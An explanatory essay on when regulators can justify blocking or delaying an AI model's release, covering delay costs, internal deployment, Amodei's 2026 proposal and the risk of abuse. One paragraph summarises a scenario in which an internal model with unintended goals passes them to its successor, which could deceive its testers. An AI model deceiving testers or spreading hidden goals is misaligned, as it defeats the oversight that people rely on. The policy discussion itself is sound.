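The medical model shows when a worry about unintended consequences can justify waiting, even if nobody can attach a probability to it. The model saves a net 450 lives a year, so delaying its release by a month means about 38 more deaths. Suppose a reviewer fears that the model has a flaw that could kill 100,000 people. The delay is worthwhile if a month of investigation has more than about a 1 in 2,700 chance of finding and preventing that disaster. Reviewers needn't agree on the chance if they all think it is well above that figure.

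An unquantified worry can therefore be enough for a pause if somebody could learn something useful during it. The objector should be able to describe how the harm might happen and what evidence would settle the matter. "Something might go wrong" is true of every release, and no test could resolve it. A month's pause with nothing to investigate would lead to 38 more deaths without better informing the decision.

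An objector should need more than an unanswered question to block the model permanently. The loss from a permanent block rises to 450 lives every year, and investigators eventually have nothing new to learn. The deciders then have to choose on the evidence they have, and if it is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses.

### If development continues behind the block

Blocking a public release may achieve little if the developer keeps using the model internally. A company that finishes a new model every three months and holds each one back for six months would have models two generations ahead of the public's. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this gap could be more dangerous than the release.

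In the scenario the post describes, a company uses an internal model to automate its research and build a stronger one. If the internal model has goals that nobody intended, it can pass them on to its successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to deceive its testers or win the argument about releasing it, so a check at that stage comes too late. Meanwhile, outsiders have only older models to study and don't realise how quickly the technology is improving. A few people at the company also hold more and more of the power. The post tentatively advises against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and internal use.

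The post also gives counterarguments in favor of delaying public release. Public release gives criminals access, and delaying the first models that could help cause a catastrophe probably lowers the risk in the short term. Rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its answers, which the post describes as plausibly the greatest downside of releasing one. Delaying public release might also make it politically easier to delay development later.

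The post's argument matters more if the main fear is loss of control rather than misuse. Even then, releasing a model closes the gap only until the company trains a better one. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* draws the more direct conclusion that governments should restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. (Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.) A blocker with power over training and internal use could hold back a model at whichever stage is dangerous, but would need inspectors inside the company, because nobody outside can see a model in training.

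### Amodei's proposal and the risk of abuse

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model's deployment, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. An outside body would first test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The law would have to protect against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by late November Amodei wanted the power to cover training and internal use as well, under a well-defined process.

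Some suspect that the plan serves Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, and Karpf later wrote that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Compulsory tests do burden small companies more, although the June plan would exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. Karpf also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself, but the plan would let officials shut down Anthropic's own training. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right, but legislators should get advice on the details from someone else.

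The more serious danger is that officials would use the power against companies they dislike. Two days after Amodei's June essay, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models. Rozenshtein describes the order as a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Even when officials act in good faith, companies that can't predict the next order may be afraid to question it. PYMNTS reports that an adviser to the large AI developers told Politico the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

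Officials have already blocked models without a law designed for the purpose, which is an argument for writing the power into law. A good law would name the harms that justify a block and require officials to treat models with the same test results alike. It would also require written reasons, which a judge could read in private if they included instructions for an attack. If the equal-treatment rule had applied to the June order, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that rival models could write the same exploit.

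Legislators would also have to decide which harms to include. Newman and colleagues recommend risk thresholds for eight kinds, including manipulation, toxicity and discrimination. These harms are real, and Amodei's four dangers would not have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o. But an official who wanted to punish a chatbot for its politics could easily call its answers manipulative or toxic, and would find it much harder to claim that it helps people make smallpox. Fines, lawsuits and orders to correct a fault are safer ways to deal with the broader harms because they leave the system available during the dispute.

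For the narrower list, officials may have to act before anyone can prove danger. The law could let them block a model at once, but end the block after 30 days unless they persuade a judge to extend it. A mistaken or vindictive order would still delay a company and its users by a month.
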